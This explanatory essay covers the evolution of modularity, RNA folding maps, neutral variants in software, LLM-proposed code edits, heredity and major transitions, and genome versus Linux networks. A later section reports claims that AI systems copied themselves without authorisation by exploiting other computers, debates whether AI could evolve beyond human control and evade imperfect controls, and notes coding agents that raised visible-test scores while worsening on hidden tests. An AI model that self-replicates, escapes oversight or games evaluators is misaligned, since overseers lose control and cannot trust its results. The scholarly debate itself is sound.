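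If connection costs can produce modules, the modularity of organisms doesn't show that selection favoured evolvability, though it is often taken to. These costs also help explain how modularity could begin, since selection acts on present differences and the benefits of evolvability come later. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs create the first modules and that selection for evolvability, which needs some modules to act on, then extends them. Combining connection costs with modularly varying goals did produce more modular networks than connection costs alone.

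*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) offers another explanation of how bodies may have acquired modules. One genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of a body, and keeping the groups of genes separate prevents a new pattern from disrupting the old ones. This explanation doesn't require a fluctuating environment, so it fits the development of plants and animals better. It could be true along with the others, since modules need not all have the same origin.

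### Modules by design

Engineers don't have to wait for these conditions, because they can divide a problem into parts before building a solution, as Friedberg, Dunham and North did when their learning machines at last succeeded. The chess agents in *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) combine this planning with evolution. Their designers gave each agent eight modules with defined roles and let an evolutionary algorithm work out the wiring inside each one. The algorithm can improve the modules but cannot remove the boundaries between them.

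Designers can also accept extra work or parts now for a benefit they expect later. Hora's extra joining steps are wasted if the phone never rings, and the modular circuit with 11 gates is larger than it needs to be for a single fixed goal. Selection discards such overhead unless it brings a present benefit, whereas an engineer can keep it because the specification will probably change next year. An engineer can also refuse a shortcut between two modules that would help today. Engineers do not always do either, especially under a deadline, and a large program can become tangled in the same way as an evolved circuit.

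A planned division can also be wrong. The circuits gained from their modules because each XOR stayed the same while the rule for combining them changed. If the boundaries had cut through an XOR, every change to that function would have required coordinated changes on both sides. An engineer who divides a system in advance predicts which parts will need to change together, and the modules speed up improvement only to the extent that the prediction is right.

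## RNA folding and the map from instructions to function

To predict which parts of a system will need to change together, an engineer must know something about how changes in the instructions change the product. For most organisms nobody can work this out in detail, because DNA affects the body only through growth and development. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is a useful exception. How it folds largely determines what it does in a cell, and a computer can predict the fold of a short chain almost instantly. Researchers can therefore study the whole map from sequence to shape, including shapes that evolution has never produced.

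### From sequence to shape

RNA is a chain of four types of building block, written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself because G binds to C, A to U and, more weakly, G to U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, or "shape" for short. Folding programs look for the most stable pattern, which is the one with the lowest free energy.

In the invented sequence GGGGAAAACCCC, the first four letters bind to the last four, and the four As between them form a loop. Biologists write this shape as ((((....)))), with brackets for paired letters and dots for unpaired ones. Replacing an A in the loop with a U will probably leave the shape unchanged, but replacing the second G with an A must change it, because A does not bind to C. The sequence is the genotype, the shape is the phenotype, and the physics of folding maps one to the other.

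There are far more RNA sequences than shapes. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible sequences of 12 letters fold into just 57 shapes. The 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters fold into 11,218, an average of about 98 million sequences per shape. But 95% of the 20-letter sequences fold into only 10% of the shapes. These counts simplify by giving each sequence a single shape. Real RNA molecules switch between several shapes, and *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023) extends the map to include them.

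### Neutral networks

A sequence of 30 letters has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, since each letter can change into three others. Some of these neighbours fold into the same shape, some of their neighbours do too, and so on. A neutral network is a set of sequences that share a shape and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift across such a network for many generations without any change in shape, as long as selection removes the mutants that leave it.

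Drift matters because different sequences on the network have different neighbours. A mutation might produce shape B from one sequence and shape C from another. So a population that has spread out can reach many more new shapes with one mutation than it could at the start, even though all its members still have the old shape. A few mutations are enough to get from the sequences that share any given shape to almost every other shape.

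The sequences that fold into one shape usually form several separate networks. One reason is that turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair takes two mutations, and the first breaks the pair. A population on one network may therefore never find a shape that can be reached only from another, so what it can evolve depends partly on where it started.

### Robustness and evolvability

Robustness seems to work against evolvability, yet drift along a neutral network is possible only if many mutations leave the shape intact. Andreas Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, resolved the conflict by measuring both properties separately for sequences and for shapes. (He is not the Wagner who wrote with Altenberg.)

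| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Of a sequence | Share of its neighbours that have the same shape | Number of different new shapes among its neighbours |
| Of a shape | The same share, averaged over all sequences with that shape | Number of different new shapes among the neighbours of all those sequences |

Among 75,000 sequences of 30 letters, Wagner found that the more robust sequences had fewer new shapes around them, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between robustness and evolvability. Among 25,000 shapes, the more robust ones were more evolvable, with a correlation of +0.55. A robust shape typically belongs to far more sequences, which outweighs the smaller variety around each one. In Wagner's samples, the number of sequences per shape varied by a factor of 1,600, while the robustness of sequences varied by a factor of only 37. Different sequences on the same network also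 had mostly different shapes around them.

The +0.55 correlation probably overstates the relationship. Even the rarer shapes in the sample are each formed by about a trillion sequences, too many to survey, so Wagner counted the new shapes among the neighbors of 100 sequences and multiplied that count by how common the original shape was. Since common shapes are also more robust, this method produces part of the correlation.

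Wagner's simulations of evolving populations avoid this problem. He compared a robust shape, formed by about one in a thousand random sequences, with a less robust one, formed by about one in a million. Each population began as 500 copies of one sequence. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and copies of the mutants that kept the shape replaced those that lost it. After ten generations, populations with the more robust shape had an average of 2,118 other shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for the others. Fewer of the mutants in the more robust populations had lost the shape and been replaced, so those populations had become more diverse.

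All these measures count new shapes whether or not they are useful, so they are closer to the broad definition of evolvability than to Altenberg's. Wagner also chose target shapes at random and mutated sequences towards them, rejecting any mutation that made the shape less similar to the target. Although robustness gives a population more shapes to choose from, the robustness of the starting sequence had almost no effect on how long the search took. The typical search passed through 63 other shapes on the way, so the starting point soon ceased to matter.

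Robustness can still lead to real improvement. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which virus populations founded by robust clones evolved greater resistance to heat than those founded by less robust ones. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds that Wagner's result for shapes also holds outside RNA, in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer.

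### Why simple shapes are common

Random sequences mostly produce simple shapes, meaning shapes with short descriptions. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains why with another version of the typing monkeys. Suppose a monkey at a keyboard with *M* keys has to produce the digits 01 repeated 500 times. If it types the digits directly, its chance of success is 1/*M*^1000. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey only has to type a 21-character command to print "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to 1/*M*^21.

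Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an approximate limit for many such maps:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

*P*(*x*) is the probability that a random input produces the output *x*, *K*(*x*) is the approximate length of the shortest description of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit on *P*(*x*), so a shape that needs ten more bits than another has a limit about a thousand times lower. The formula gives only a maximum, so some simple shapes are rare too. For RNA chains of 55 letters, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes.

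The formula applies only if the map's rules are simple compared with its outputs, as the rules of folding are. When Dingle and colleagues tested a map made from a table of random numbers, it favoured some outputs over others, but it did not favour simple ones.

The bias also appears in nature. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) sorted RNA shapes by broad layout and compared a database of natural molecules with random sequences. For chains of 126 letters, about a trillion layouts are possible, but the database contained only 68, all among the most common in the random sample. At each length studied, between a thousand and a million random sequences were enough to find essentially all the natural layouts. How often each layout appeared in the database also correlated closely with how often it appeared in the random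 sample.

The result of this comparison could also arise because natural selection favors the same shapes, or because biologists have collected them more often. Johnston and colleagues ruled out the first explanation in a simulation of self-assembling tiles by giving every 16-tile shape the same maximum fitness. The 17 most symmetrical of the 13 million possible shapes still made up about 30% of the outcomes. Selection can act only on the variants that mutation supplies, so if the best solution is complex, a blind search may never try it.

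### Random edits to working programs

Programs have neutral networks too. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, from short sorting routines to widely used tools. They copied, deleted or swapped whole statements, or single instructions in the compiled version, and changed only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs passed all their tests, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. In a later study of Java software, *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), 23,445 of 180,207 random variants passed their tests, which is 13% of all the variants and 24% of those that compiled.

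Conventional programs are therefore less fragile than people tend to think, if random changes move whole statements or instructions instead of scrambling single characters. Koza's changes similarly moved whole branches.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a variant works when the test checks less. In the study by Schulte and colleagues, an average of 26.7% of variants passed for sorting programs whose tests covered all the code, and 43.7% passed for everyday software with less complete tests. When a test checked only that a sorting program ran without crashing, 84.8% passed. Weak tests inflate the figure but do not account for all of it. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 passing variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten differed in internal values that did not affect the result, and one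 had lost an optimisation.

A variant can also pass because nothing has changed. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,232 edits proposed by language models using an automatic classifier, which labelled 2,711 of them "No change". The classifier matched human labels only 66% of the time on new data, but its most common mistake was to confuse unchanged code with added code that never runs, and neither affects what a program does.

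Even a change that raises a program's score may not improve the program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed systems in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator selects among them. The researchers rescored some of the resulting programs on hidden tests. On one programming problem, one system's changes gained 1,606 rating points, while another's lost 1,610 despite a higher score on the visible tests.

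Neutral variants can become useful when requirements change. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the existing tests. They then ran new tests that exposed the bugs. About one variant in 270 fixed a bug, and together the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Most of these fixes changed code some distance from the bug. Schulte and colleagues also accumulated 250 neutral edits in a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, which suggests that its neutral network extends a long way.

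### What a designer adds

Wagner obtained the sequences for his experiments by inverse folding, in which a program starts from a desired shape and searches for a sequence that folds into it. The program can work backwards, which evolution cannot do, because it contains a model of how sequences map to shapes. It can therefore find sequences even for a shape that only one random sequence in a million forms. Most designers have a much less complete model, but it still lets them reject many bad ideas before testing them.

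Suppose that one in a thousand possible edits to a program would improve it, and that a programmer tests only the edits that look promising. The chance that a tested edit helps is

*ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*e*),

where *h* is the share of all edits that help, here 0.001, *t* is the share of helpful edits that look promising, and *e* is the share of unhelpful edits that look promising. If *t* is 80%, the results are as follows:

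| Unhelpful edits that look promising | Chance that a tested edit helps |
|---|---|
| 80% (no understanding of the map) | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 44% |

A programmer who wrongly approves one unhelpful edit in a hundred gets 74 times as many improvements per test as a random search, while one who cannot tell helpful edits from unhelpful ones has no advantage. In every row, the programmer rejects a fifth of the edits that would have helped, including any that work for reasons nobody has thought of.

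Understanding matters even more when several changes must work together. If an improvement requires ten new parts and a designer gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole design works on the first attempt 35% of the time. At 50% per part, it works about once in a thousand attempts. A designer with a good model can therefore make large jumps that evolution could make only through a series of working intermediates, but the chance of success falls steeply as the model gets worse.

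A designer can also learn from a failure by looking for its cause, whereas natural selection removes a failed variant without recording what was wrong with it. If one line of a 1,000-line program is faulty, finding it by checking one line at a time takes about 500 checks on average. An engineer who knows what the program should have computed by the halfway point can tell which half contains the fault, and can find the line in about ten checks by repeating this. Self-rewriting agents depend on the same kind of diagnosis when they read records of their own failures. This diagnosis requires knowing what each part should do, which is difficult when every part affects all the others.

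### When a language model proposes the changes

Language models also have a partial model of the map, learned from large amounts of code. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) compared edits to a video-processing program by GPT-3.5, an early language model, with random changes to the program's statements. The tests were passed by 292 of the model's 645 edits and 91 of the 967 random changes. With a prompt that did not specify the required format, none of the model's 1,000 edits passed.

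In a second experiment, Brownlee and colleagues searched for edits that made the program faster. About 7% of the random statement edits did, compared with 20% of the model's edits with the most detailed prompt. But the model's typical gain was smaller, at 95 milliseconds compared with 137. Multiplying the success rate by the typical gain gives the model roughly twice as much improvement per trial. A random edit produced the largest gain, 508 milliseconds, while the model's best was 395. Current models are far more capable, so these figures illustrate the trade-off better than they measure its current size.

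The loss of variety has persisted in newer models. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these sequences, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation did not converge similarly. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed runs that did include selection, but about 30% of the lines the models added were still exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The models also mostly adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

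Designers base their proposals on what they already understand. This saves many trials in familiar parts of the map, but in poorly understood parts it can exclude good solutions without making the remaining proposals much better than random ones. Neural network weights are an extreme case, since *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the structure that training produces as incomprehensible. When nobody can predict the effects of changes, the rate of improvement again depends mainly on how many variants designers can test and how different those variants are.

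## How inheritance has changed, from genes to culture to copied code

A good change helps later generations only if they inherit it. How much progress a lineage keeps depends on how it stores useful changes and who can receive them. Living things have altered how they store and pass on these changes only a few times in nearly four billion years.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

In a 1995 book, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called rare reorganisations of life "major transitions". Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. Their list also includes the origins of sex and human language. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts the total at seven or eight. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not think any of them was inevitable and,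 according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), allowed that there might never be another.

The events usually listed as major evolutionary transitions differ in kind. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes changes in how organisms store and transmit information from changes that also create a new unit of selection, such as a body whose cells depend on one another to reproduce. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes that a transition should change what can evolve. Recombination, cultural learning and gene transfer between species all meet that standard, although gene transfer is not usually on the list. All three affect how fast improvements accumulate.

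They also build on an older feature, which Maynard Smith and Szathmáry call unlimited heredity. When heredity is limited, offspring can inherit only a few states. Some chemical cycles, for example, make more of their own ingredients and so reproduce in a sense, but most alterations stop the cycle, and selection soon runs out of variants that work. Heredity is unlimited when the possible states far outnumber the individuals that could ever live. A gene of 1,000 letters has 4^1000 possible sequences, a number with 603 digits. A cell can copy any of them with the same machinery because it copies letter by letter.

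Like genes, language and source code can carry an unlimited range of information. A monkey species with a handful of alarm calls cannot use them to pass on a new technique. Unlimited heredity allows improvement to continue, though it may still be very slow.

### One bit or ten thousand per generation

Suppose two bacteria in a population each acquire a different helpful mutation. If the bacteria reproduce only by dividing, the descendants of the two compete, and one mutation usually disappears unless it arises again in the winning line. Lenski's bacteria lose many helpful mutations this way. Recombination can combine both mutations in one descendant.

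In "Why have sex?", a chapter of his textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay (2002) calculated how much a population gains by mixing genes from two parents. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Half the bits are good at the start. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. In the asexual version, each parent has two children, which are copies of it with a few bits flipped at random. In the sexual version, random couples have four children each, and a child takes each bit from either parent with equal chance. Both versions therefore produce the same number of children, or trials, per generation.

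Without recombination, the population gains about one bit of information per generation after a short initial spurt. Selection keeps the better half of the children, a yes-or-no choice worth one bit per child, and no lineage can use what another has gained. More mutation does not help much, because once most bits are good, most random flips do harm.

Recombination creates variety without this cost, since children have as many good bits as their parents on average. They also differ widely. If half of the bits are good at random, two parents differ at about *G*/2 positions, and at each of these the child's bit is like a coin toss. The number of good bits among the children of one couple then has a standard deviation of √(*G*/8), and selecting the better half of all children raises the average by an amount in proportion to that spread. MacKay's result is

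gain in good bits per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(*G* *f*(1 − *f*)),

where *f* is the share of bits that are already good. A genome a hundred times as large therefore gains ten times as fast.

With a genome of 100 million bits, a sexual population can gain information at a rate on the order of 10,000 bits per generation, the square root of the genome size, while an asexual population gains about one. More exactly, the formula gives the sexual population about 3,100 additional good bits per generation at the start, and all its bits are good after roughly 25,000 generations. At one good bit per generation, the asexual population would need 50 million generations to correct its 50 million bad bits. Since the number of trials is the same, nearly all of this difference is due to evolvability.

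The model assumes almost ideal conditions. Each bit contributes equally to fitness whatever the others are, whereas in the bacteria whose evolution Woods and colleagues replayed, one mutation cancelled the benefit of another. Survival depends only on fitness, not luck. Every bit recombines separately, although neighbouring genes on a real chromosome are usually inherited together. The population must be large enough to keep both versions of every bit until selection has acted on them, and the environment must not change.

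Other assumptions give a very different answer. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 finding that the genetic information expressed in a part of an organism typically grows by only a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. Worden's limit depends on the selection pressure on that part, while MacKay adds up gains over the whole genome under severe and faultless selection. MacKay's 10,000 bits is therefore better evidence for the value of recombination than for the speed of evolution in any actual species.

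### Genes from other species

Sexual recombination mostly combines versions of the same genes within one species. Bacteria can take up genes from unrelated species, a process called horizontal gene transfer. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that this is especially common among bacteria and similar single-celled organisms but also occurs in plants and animals.

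A bacterium that receives a gene for antibiotic resistance gains a working function in one step. Selection has already refined that gene over many generations in another lineage, so the change is both larger and more likely to be useful than a random mutation. The gene still has to work in its new host. An enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic can often work without much help from the rest of the cell, which makes its gene easy to transfer. A wing or an eye depends on many genes that act together during growth, so no single transfer could supply one. Gene transfer therefore favors the same modularity that helped the evolved circuits adapt to new goals.

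### What culture adds

When a bird discovers how to open a milk bottle, its chicks are no better at it unless they watch. With cultural learning, a potter who finds a better glaze can teach it to others the same week, and they can improve it further without waiting for another generation.

A child has two genetic parents but can have any number of teachers. Boudry and Friederich distinguish vertical transmission from parents, horizontal transmission between members of the same generation, and oblique transmission from older people other than the parents. Learners can combine techniques from several sources, much as recombination combines mutations. Companies do the same when they put features from several competitors into one product.

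Learning from several teachers can also correct their individual mistakes. In an invented example, a craft has twenty steps, and each teacher gets any given step wrong 5% of the time. An apprentice with one teacher learns all twenty steps correctly only 36% of the time. An apprentice who watches three teachers and adopts whatever at least two of them do succeeds 86% of the time, provided the teachers' mistakes are independent. If all three learned from the same master, they may share errors, which would shrink the benefit.

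Writing improves retention further because readers can go back to the original instead of relying on the last person's memory. Errors then need not accumulate from one generation to the next, and a technique can survive a period when nobody practises it. Better retention may partly explain why artefacts in Perreault's data accumulated more change over long periods than animal bodies did.

Learning from others is still slow, because people have to compress what they know into words or demonstrations, and each learner has to rebuild the skill from these. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, calls this a low-bandwidth bottleneck in human cultural evolution. Also, not everything that spreads is an improvement. Boudry and Friederich mention superstitions, addictions and catchy tunes, which people pass on whether or not they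 benefit from them.

### Exact copies, rollback and single parts

Computers remove much of this bottleneck, though not mainly by copying more accurately than cells do. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most one per ten billion letters of DNA copied. At that rate, a cell makes less than one error on average when it copies the three billion letters of a human genome.

How much the copy contains matters more. DNA leaves out nearly everything an organism learned, and a textbook leaves out much of what its author knew. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of an AI system can include its memory as well as its program. Once an AI system is trained, a thousand copies can work without further training if there are enough computers to run them, whereas a thousand engineers would each need years of training.

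Developers can also save a system before they change it and restore it if the change fails. Lenski's team can do this for its bacteria by freezing samples, but a wild population keeps an older version only while some of its members still carry it. In a small asexual population, the last member free of harmful mutations can be lost by chance, and the population may never recover that genotype. Biologists call the resulting build-up of harmful mutations Muller's ratchet.

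Rollback makes risky changes worth trying. Suppose a change raises performance by 10% half the time and lowers it by 20% the other half. A lineage that keeps every change loses about 6% per change in the long run, while one that undoes the failures gains about 5% per trial. This works only if someone notices the failures, because a flaw that the tests miss passes into every copy just as an improvement does.

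Digital systems can also exchange individual parts. A programmer can copy one function from another program, and self-rewriting agents can reuse edits from one another's lineages. Developers can change a neural network's behaviour by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while the original weights stay fixed. They can then share only the adapter. They can also merge the weights of related models or start a new model from an older one. Genewein and colleagues add that identical AI systems can pool the weight adjustments each has calculated from its own experience.

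An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for or a closely related one, just as a borrowed gene works only in a suitable host. Records of another agent's experience can also mislead, because they show what the agent did but may omit the information that made that action a good choice.

Exact copying also produces no variety by itself. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they reproduce without mutating. In a digital lineage, almost all useful variation has to come from whoever or whatever edits the copies. If the editor is a language model that keeps returning to the same few ideas, the copies will vary little.

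### Evolvable AI as a new transition

Müller and colleagues argue that AI which combines such inheritance with Darwinian selection could bring about another major transition in evolution. One of them, Szathmáry, developed the original theory of these transitions with Maynard Smith. They see early signs in how developers pass on changes as adapters and recipes for merging models, which they regard as a new form of heredity. They also see teams of agents starting to function as higher-level units, as cells did when they formed bodies. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

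Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to acquire new functions by borrowing existing code instead of relying on random changes. An agent built on a language model can work out which function it lacks, find suitable code in a public library, adapt it and install it. They compare this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes and to cancer. The patient's genome already contains programs that make cells grow and move in an embryo, and a tumour can reactivate them, so it does not have to evolve every ability it uses. But bacteria take up whatever DNA they encounter, and tumours are restricted to one genome. An AI agent can search a vast stock of code for a particular function, so the changes it tries can be larger and more likely to help.

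The same abilities would make such a system hard to control if people no longer chose which variants survive. As evidence, Müller and colleagues cite Tierra, a simulation in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Selection depended only on how well the programs copied themselves. Some evolved into parasites that omitted their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Tierra's programs were far simpler than current AI, so the simulation shows that cheating can evolve without intelligence, but not how quickly it would evolve in language models.

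Müller and colleagues also expect imperfect controls to make matters worse. A measure that removes most self-copying systems leaves the ones best able to evade it, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), they therefore call for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

### Whether people are breeding AI

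Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like breeding than natural selection. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that AI systems vary, differ in success and pass on their traits, and that competition will therefore favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions for natural selection, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders selected many dogs for obedience, and a dog that attacks people may leave no descendants. Whether selection favours selfishness therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they want.

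By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous if their breeders select for it, as with fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich don't expect the process to become blind if AI starts to improve itself, because an intelligent system would choose its own changes with foresight. However, they agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be gravely dangerous.

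Müller and colleagues object that farmers selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help an animal escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about current agents, because a chess program can apply its strength only to chess, while an agent can write and run code.

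The two sides also disagree about freely available models, which thousands of people can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry answers that dog breeds and crops also came from thousands of breeders who never coordinated, and that their differing aims make it less likely that all lineages will develop the same dangerous trait.

In July 2026 the dispute turned to how much control people still have. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test complex AI only by its behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. They add that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders may not understand what they select, but points out that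 dog breeders worked this way for millennia. He does not discuss the self-copying examples there, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Those examples matter because Boudry and Friederich's own test for domestication is control of reproduction. An AI system that copies itself without permission has escaped that control, at least briefly. But it has begun to evolve only if its copies also differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread.

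### People and AI as one unit

Paul Rainey considers a transition in which people and AI come to reproduce together. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage itself produces a new component that then becomes part of what parents pass to offspring. Such components can also become separate lineages. Some dog tumours, for example, descend from the cells of a single animal and now spread from dog to dog.

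Rainey describes three ways in which AI could affect human evolution. AI systems might persist and improve through retraining without reproducing, as current language models broadly do, and so change the conditions under which people live and have children. They might instead form their own reproducing lineages and partner with people, as separate microbes once did with each other. Or each child might receive an AI system derived from its parents' systems, including what the parents had taught them. In the last two cases, selection could act on the person and AI together, because the pair would have offspring that resemble it.

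Businesses vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce, and a new branch or spin-off inherits the parent company's know-how only imperfectly. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, the company could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Competition might then favour the companies whose copies worked best and, within those companies, the people who fitted in with the AI's routines.

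Rainey warns that people might not remain in charge of such a combination of people and AI. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its own genes. People could end up in a role like the mitochondrion's even though they created AI. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and it depends on stable rules for passing on AI systems. No society has yet adopted such rules.

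Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards the transition, which they take to be AI lineages evolving outside human control. Boudry and Friederich see no such shift as long as people decide what to copy. In Rainey's account, a transition could occur even if people approved every copy. Managers might choose each new AI system deliberately while competition selected among their companies, so the managers would be under selection along with the systems they chose.

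These disagreements are mainly about who will act as the evaluator, and less about how quickly AI could improve. Boudry and Friederich think foresight and borrowing between lineages make AI development less Darwinian. Müller and colleagues cite the same features as reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms do. Both can be right, because foresight makes a trial more likely to help, and exchange between lineages gave MacKay's sexual population its enormous advantage.

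## A bacterium and an operating system compared, and how dependencies slow improvement

Because digital copies are exact, a programmer rarely has to write the same function twice. Other parts of the program can call the existing one, which means they run it and use the result. Each caller then depends on the shared function, and a change that suits one caller may break another. Cells have a similar problem when many processes rely on one gene.

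*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan and colleagues, 2010) examines this in the bacterium *E. coli* and in Linux, an operating system that thousands of programmers have extended since 1991. People often call the genome an organism's operating system. Mark Gerstein, one of the researchers, says in the press release *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010) that the team wanted to test that analogy.

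### Two control networks

Some bacterial genes make proteins that attach to DNA and switch other genes on. In Linux, functions call other functions. Both systems are networks of control, and Yan and colleagues sorted the members of each into three groups. *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) describes these as master regulators, which control other parts but are controlled by none; middle managers, which control some parts and are controlled by others; and workhorses, which control nothing. In this comparison, a module is a master regulator together with the parts it controls.

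| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators and middle managers | Under 5% of genes | Over 80% of 12,391 functions |
| What controls a typical workhorse | One gene or a few | Many middle managers |
| Modules that overlap with others | 5% | About 80% |
| Oldest parts | Workhorses | Often managers and regulators |
| Change in the old parts | Little | Heavy rewriting |

In the bacterium, a few regulators control many other genes, most of which have only one regulator. In Linux, many higher-level functions call the same small set of generic functions.

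The two networks have also changed differently over time. The bacterium's workhorses do basic jobs such as building DNA and tolerate very little change, and many of them are also found in other microbes. The genes above them are younger and have changed more, although Yan and colleagues found that selection tightly constrains the hubs, the genes with the most connections. In Linux, the most connected parts are the generic functions, which change quickly because programmers keep adjusting them.

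### What reuse costs

Gerstein explains in the same release that building on existing routines saves programmers time and money, but that "even simple updates to a generic routine can be very disruptive". This is the software equivalent of pleiotropy. Suppose a change to a shared part has a probability *q* of breaking each of the *n* parts that use it, independently of the rest. The chance that it breaks none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The figures below are invented, with *q* at 1% for a blind change and 0.01% for a change by someone who has studied the parts that use the shared one.

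| Parts that use the shared part | Blind change breaks nothing | Informed change breaks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

When a thousand other parts depend on one part, random mutation can almost never change it successfully, but a careful programmer still can nine times out of ten. Programmers can also edit the dependent parts in the same update, whereas a cell would need several matching mutations at once. Foresight therefore lets designed systems reuse parts far more than evolved ones could, but this reuse requires steady maintenance because someone has to study the dependent parts before every change.

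The comparison probably makes the bacterium look more modular than it is, because a link in the Linux network means that one function uses another, while a link in the bacterial network means that one gene controls another. Ribosomes make all of the bacterium's proteins, but a map of gene control doesn't show this shared dependence as an overlap between modules. Sharing a function in Linux does no harm unless someone needs to change it.

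Bacteria reuse parts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes how Sergei Maslov and Tin Yau Pang compared how often components occur in bacterial genomes and in Linux installations. Their data covered 500 bacterial species and 200,000 software packages on more than two million computers, according to Research & Development World. In both, the most common components were the ones that many others rely on.

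The claim that overlap makes Linux crash more is also an inference from the network's shape and history, not from a count of failures. *E. coli* also doesn't represent all organisms. Zimmer notes that human genes often have many switches each, so the human network might turn out to be top-heavy like Linux once someone maps it.

Linux still has only a few heavily used functions. The Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) covers 259,939 functions in the Linux kernel, the core of the system. Many are called only once or twice, and very few are called very often. According to the page, call graphs are noisy because they include calls to standard libraries and leftovers from earlier structures. Some of the overlap in the older comparison may be such noise.

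### Designed systems can be tangled too

Programmers know the benefits of modules but don't always build them. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared Linux with the web browser Mozilla by recording each program's dependencies in a design structure matrix, a grid with one row and one column for every part. A mark in row 5, column 8 means a change to part 8 affects part 5. Most marks fall into compact blocks if the program is modular, but are scattered across the grid if it is tangled.

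Open-source volunteers had developed Linux, whereas Mozilla began as a commercial firm's product. According to the researchers' summary in *Management Insights* (2006), Linux was significantly more modular. Engineers then deliberately redesigned Mozilla, making it about as modular as Linux. Mozilla was a web browser both before and after the redesign, so its function cannot have required the earlier, less modular design.

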